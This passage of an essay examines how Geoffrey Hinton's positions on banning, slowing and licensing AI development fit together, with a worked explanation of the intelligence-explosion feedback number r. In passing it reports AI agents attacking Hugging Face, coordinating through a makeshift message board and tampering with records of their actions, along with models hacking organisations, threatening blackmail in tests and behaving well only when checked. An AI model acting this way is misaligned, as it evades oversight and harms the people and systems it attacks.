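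He has since said a little more about training. Developers now train a model on a huge amount of human writing, including lies and cruelty, and then use rewards to correct its behaviour. 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave on 6 October, reports that he compared this to letting a child grow up among liars and then telling it to be honest. He would rather show a model good behaviour first and bad behaviour later. At a New York conference in late May, he had asked, "Would you teach your child to read on the diaries of serial killers?"

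In the October interview he also worried that rewards might teach a clever model to pass its tests without acquiring the character the tests are meant to detect. His own proposal has the same problem, because a model rewarded for motherly behaviour might learn to be motherly only when someone is checking.

In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects this whole picture, objecting that researchers are making "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency would disappear if Marcus were right. That concedes too much, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into its systems whether or not they had any inner life. Marcus's objection is a stronger argument against the maternal proposal, because a program that has only learned how caring people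 write may not act as they do when it matters.

The proposal also fits awkwardly with the statement Hinton signed two months later, which would ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". If his plan worked, people might be safe with a superintelligence they could not control, but the statement, read strictly, would still ban it. His September 2026 remarks also made control part of the test. Perhaps he uses "control" loosely, to mean any arrangement that does not leave people dead or powerless.

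### The warnings of March and June 2026

A March 2026 article reported Hinton's warning that companies cared more about short-term profits than about where AI was heading. Fortune had already published a version of the article in August 2025, so it is not evidence of how his views changed between the October 2025 statement and his September 2026 call.

In his June warning at the New York conference, Hinton compared the race between AI companies to the evolution of human nature. Competition between groups of our ancestors favoured loyalty to one's own side and nastiness to everyone else, and he expects a race to build the smartest AI to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". He said that if he cared about humanity's future and not his stock options, he would make many different bets in the hope of developing better beings.

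Hinton gave this advice on how to build superintelligence after signing a call to prohibit it. He said that developers could still make systems that care about people, but that hardly anyone was trying. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports an undated talk in which he called for international institutes to research how to make AI benevolent. Such research is compatible with a ban as long as it stops short of superintelligence. The Sobel bill would forbid a British laboratory from trying Hinton's ideas on superintelligence itself, even if the intended result were beneficial, because the bill rules out benefit as a defence.

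### The intelligence explosion paper

Hinton signed several milder proposals soon after backing the bill. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* that he was among more than 100 experts who asked on 18 September for independent evaluators inside every leading AI company. This proposal resembles the first step of Amodei's plan. David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who also signed, said companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks.

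Ten days later, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026) published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which considers whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

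The mechanism is a feedback loop. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better systems. Against this, research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The authors express the balance as a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed and that *r* is 1.5. One doubling of total research effort then multiplies the automated workforce by:

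2^1.5 = about 2.8

The next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are now 2.8 times as many workers to do it:

2 ÷ 2.8 = about 0.71

It therefore takes 71 per cent as long as the previous one, and the one after that is quicker again. If *r* is only 0.8, the workforce grows 1.74 times, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and progress gradually fades. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether *r* is above or below 1.

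Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The authors acknowledge several reasons this condition might not be met. Training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Computing power might be the most serious obstacle. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. The authors don't know whether they do. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level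 supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

The paper does not propose a ban. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research organisation where Chan works, lists auditors inside companies, a "speed limit on capabilities growth" and a way to shut down dangerous experiments. It also recommends international agreements to pace progress if necessary. Hinton has therefore backed both a plan to measure and slow automated AI research and the Sobel bill, which could send people to prison for doing it.

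However, the absence of a ban from the paper is weak evidence of Hinton's own views. The paper has 22 authors and contains what all of them would accept, and some of them work for the companies that a ban would hit hardest. It is also compatible with a ban, since its authors worry that an explosion would leave less time for coordinating "to slow or forgo the development of certain capabilities or technologies".

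### Approval before release

Nayeema Raza conducted the 6 October interview for her podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton had recently attended a private briefing for American senators, where he liked the idea that developers should have to prove an AI product is safe before selling it, as drug companies do. AI companies now release a model and see what happens.

When Raza offered Hinton a choice between racing ahead and stopping, he reportedly called it unrealistic, saying that AI was too useful and profitable to stop and that although some companies and countries might agree to wait, others would not. He preferred to think of regulation as a steering wheel rather than brakes. He gave an A to Amodei's plan to slow down and an A+ to Amodei's courage in publishing it.

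A drug-style system would suit a model that becomes dangerous once criminals or careless customers can use it. But it would share the weakness of a ban on release alone. Hinton pointed out in the same interview that a stored model does nothing by itself and that the danger begins when a company runs it for testing.

Hinton's proposal would come much closer to the ban on development that he endorsed in the 2025 statement if it followed drug regulation more closely. American companies must give the regulator a chance to stop them before they first test a new drug on people, as well as before they sell it. An AI regulator with the same power could review a model before its first run, or review the plans before anyone trained it. Hinton doesn't seem to have discussed this option.

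### The containment letter and the November interviews

On 13 October Hinton joined around 400 scientists from 34 countries in calling for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would set standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatories argued that voluntary promises were not enough. Six companies had made such promises at the White House a month earlier, with no formal way to enforce them.

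The letter recommends strong isolation in the short term, including disconnecting such models from the internet. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that future incidents "will be far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". By then Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations.

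Yann LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Even if he is right, he may have little reason to oppose the letter, because it calls for better engineering and for someone to check it.

The letter assumes that companies will keep developing models that can hack, but in better isolation. The Sobel bill would require them to avoid materially improving that skill. Someone could support both by applying the letter's standards to existing models, but Hinton has not explained how the two would fit together.

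Hinton's remarks in November were gloomier. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reported on 4 November that he thought people might have been "better off never developing it", and that it might take a serious incident before governments regulated AI properly. Later that month he discussed Anthropic's argument for pressing on in case China gets there first. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, writes that he was not convinced. He asked whether one should join a more careful company and hope that it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy fairly describes him as being in the "slow it down, fast" camp.

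Hinton's view of China has changed the most. In 2023 he gave China as his reason for not signing the pause letter. He still expects some countries to carry on developing AI, but he no longer seems to think this is a good reason for everyone else to do so.

### Can he want all three?

A ban, a slowdown and an approval system would treat the same model differently.

| Policy | A somewhat better model than today's | Superintelligence |
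|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, as in the October 2025 statement | Allowed, on the narrow reading | Forbidden until both lifting conditions hold |
| Slowdown, as in Amodei's plan | Allowed, but later | Allowed eventually |
| Drug-style approval | On sale once a regulator accepts the evidence | On sale if a regulator ever accepts the evidence |

The simplest way to reconcile the two proposals is to suppose that Hinton wants a ban on superintelligence and an approval system for everything less capable. His wording gives this some support. In September he called developing *superintelligence* foolish, whereas in October he was talking about AI products of the kind companies already sell. He also told Raza that young people who refuse to use AI are making a mistake. An approval system could also ban superintelligence in practice, because nobody today could produce evidence that it was safe.

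But none of these sources shows Hinton setting out such a scheme himself, and one of his arguments conflicts with it. He argues that AI won't stop because the profits are too large and some countries won't wait. That argument applies to superintelligence at least as much as to lesser systems, since superintelligence could bring the largest profits.

The bill he backed doesn't keep to the division either. Its rules on skills and automated research would apply to systems far short of superintelligence, possibly even to work like Hinton's own. He told Raza that he had used GPT to revisit an algorithm for training neural networks that he worked on 30 years ago. The model found a problem in his idea and suggested an experiment, which he had it run on a small set of data and then on a larger one. Because he approved each round, this would probably be legal in London under the Sobel bill. It could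 have been a crime if he had told the model to keep experimenting without his approval until it found something.

A better explanation is his 2023 remark that stopping might be sensible but that nobody would do it. On that view, he thinks governments should ban superintelligence, but he also supports slowdowns, approvals and containment standards because governments might actually adopt them. This also fits what he said in late 2026, when he predicted in October that AI would not stop and wondered in November whether developing it had been a mistake. It explains his support for the principle of a ban better than his support for this bill, whose broadest clauses he may not have considered closely.

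### What made him more urgent?

Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity was 10 to 20 per cent in 2025, and journalists were still giving the same range in June and October 2026. But he now thinks people have less time to prepare. In late May he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and perhaps to rival Einstein within 20 years. By 13 October he was saying that "we only have a couple of years to adapt". The two remarks concern different things, since people must adapt before the most capable systems arrive, but the second is more urgent.

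Some of the evidence Hinton cites is too old to explain why he became more urgent in 2026. He told ABC in September that models had threatened blackmail in safety tests, but Anthropic had published the best-known example in May 2025, five months before the October statement. That example might explain why he signed the statement.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Hinton has cited, fits the dates much better. The attack involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to the September paper he co-wrote. OpenAI had set them to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

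Automated research is his other new reason. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, he posted on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to think it might happen soon. His paper on the subject appeared three weeks after his remarks in support of the bill, but he was presumably working on it before then. It mentions tentative projections that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is close to his "couple of years", though he has not said that his figure comes from there.

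Other events happened between the two calls, but Hinton did not cite them as reasons. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever is among those who added comments. Hinton probably noticed the statement, but there is no sign that it changed his mind.

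### Jensen Huang's attack

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast in September that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and that his figure of 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026) reports both remarks and Hinton's reply in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells most of the chips that a ban or a slowdown would leave idle, but his criticism has some merit.

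Hinton's best-known mistake was saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still train radiologists, and Hinton later said that he had been thinking only of reading images and had got the timing wrong. This mistake is a reason for caution about his claim that people have a couple of years to adapt.

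"All" is unfair, though, because Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work while most of his field disagreed, and Nvidia owes much of its present value to his having been right. He has also underestimated the pace of progress. TechRadar quotes him as saying that ten years ago he did not believe AI would have got this far. His record suggests that he is good at judging where the technology is going but unreliable about when it will get there.

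Huang is right that nobody has calculated the 10 to 20 per cent figure. Hinton more or less agrees, since he told ABC that people are estimating the risk by instinct. In his reply to Huang, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you were told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

The comparison assumes that the person who gave you the figure could know it, and Huang disputes that. But passengers would also have good reason to stay off if they heard that the engineers couldn't agree whether the brakes worked, at least until someone had inspected them. Huang should find this hard to reject, because he told Klein in the same interview that AI laboratories that lack control should not ship their products. So he and Hinton agree on more than their quarrel suggests, at least about release.

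The bus comparison also leaves out the destination. Someone with an incurable illness might well get on if there were a cure at the end of the route. But with superintelligence, everyone else would have to ride too, including people who had refused, which is a good argument for the October statement's requirement of public buy-in.
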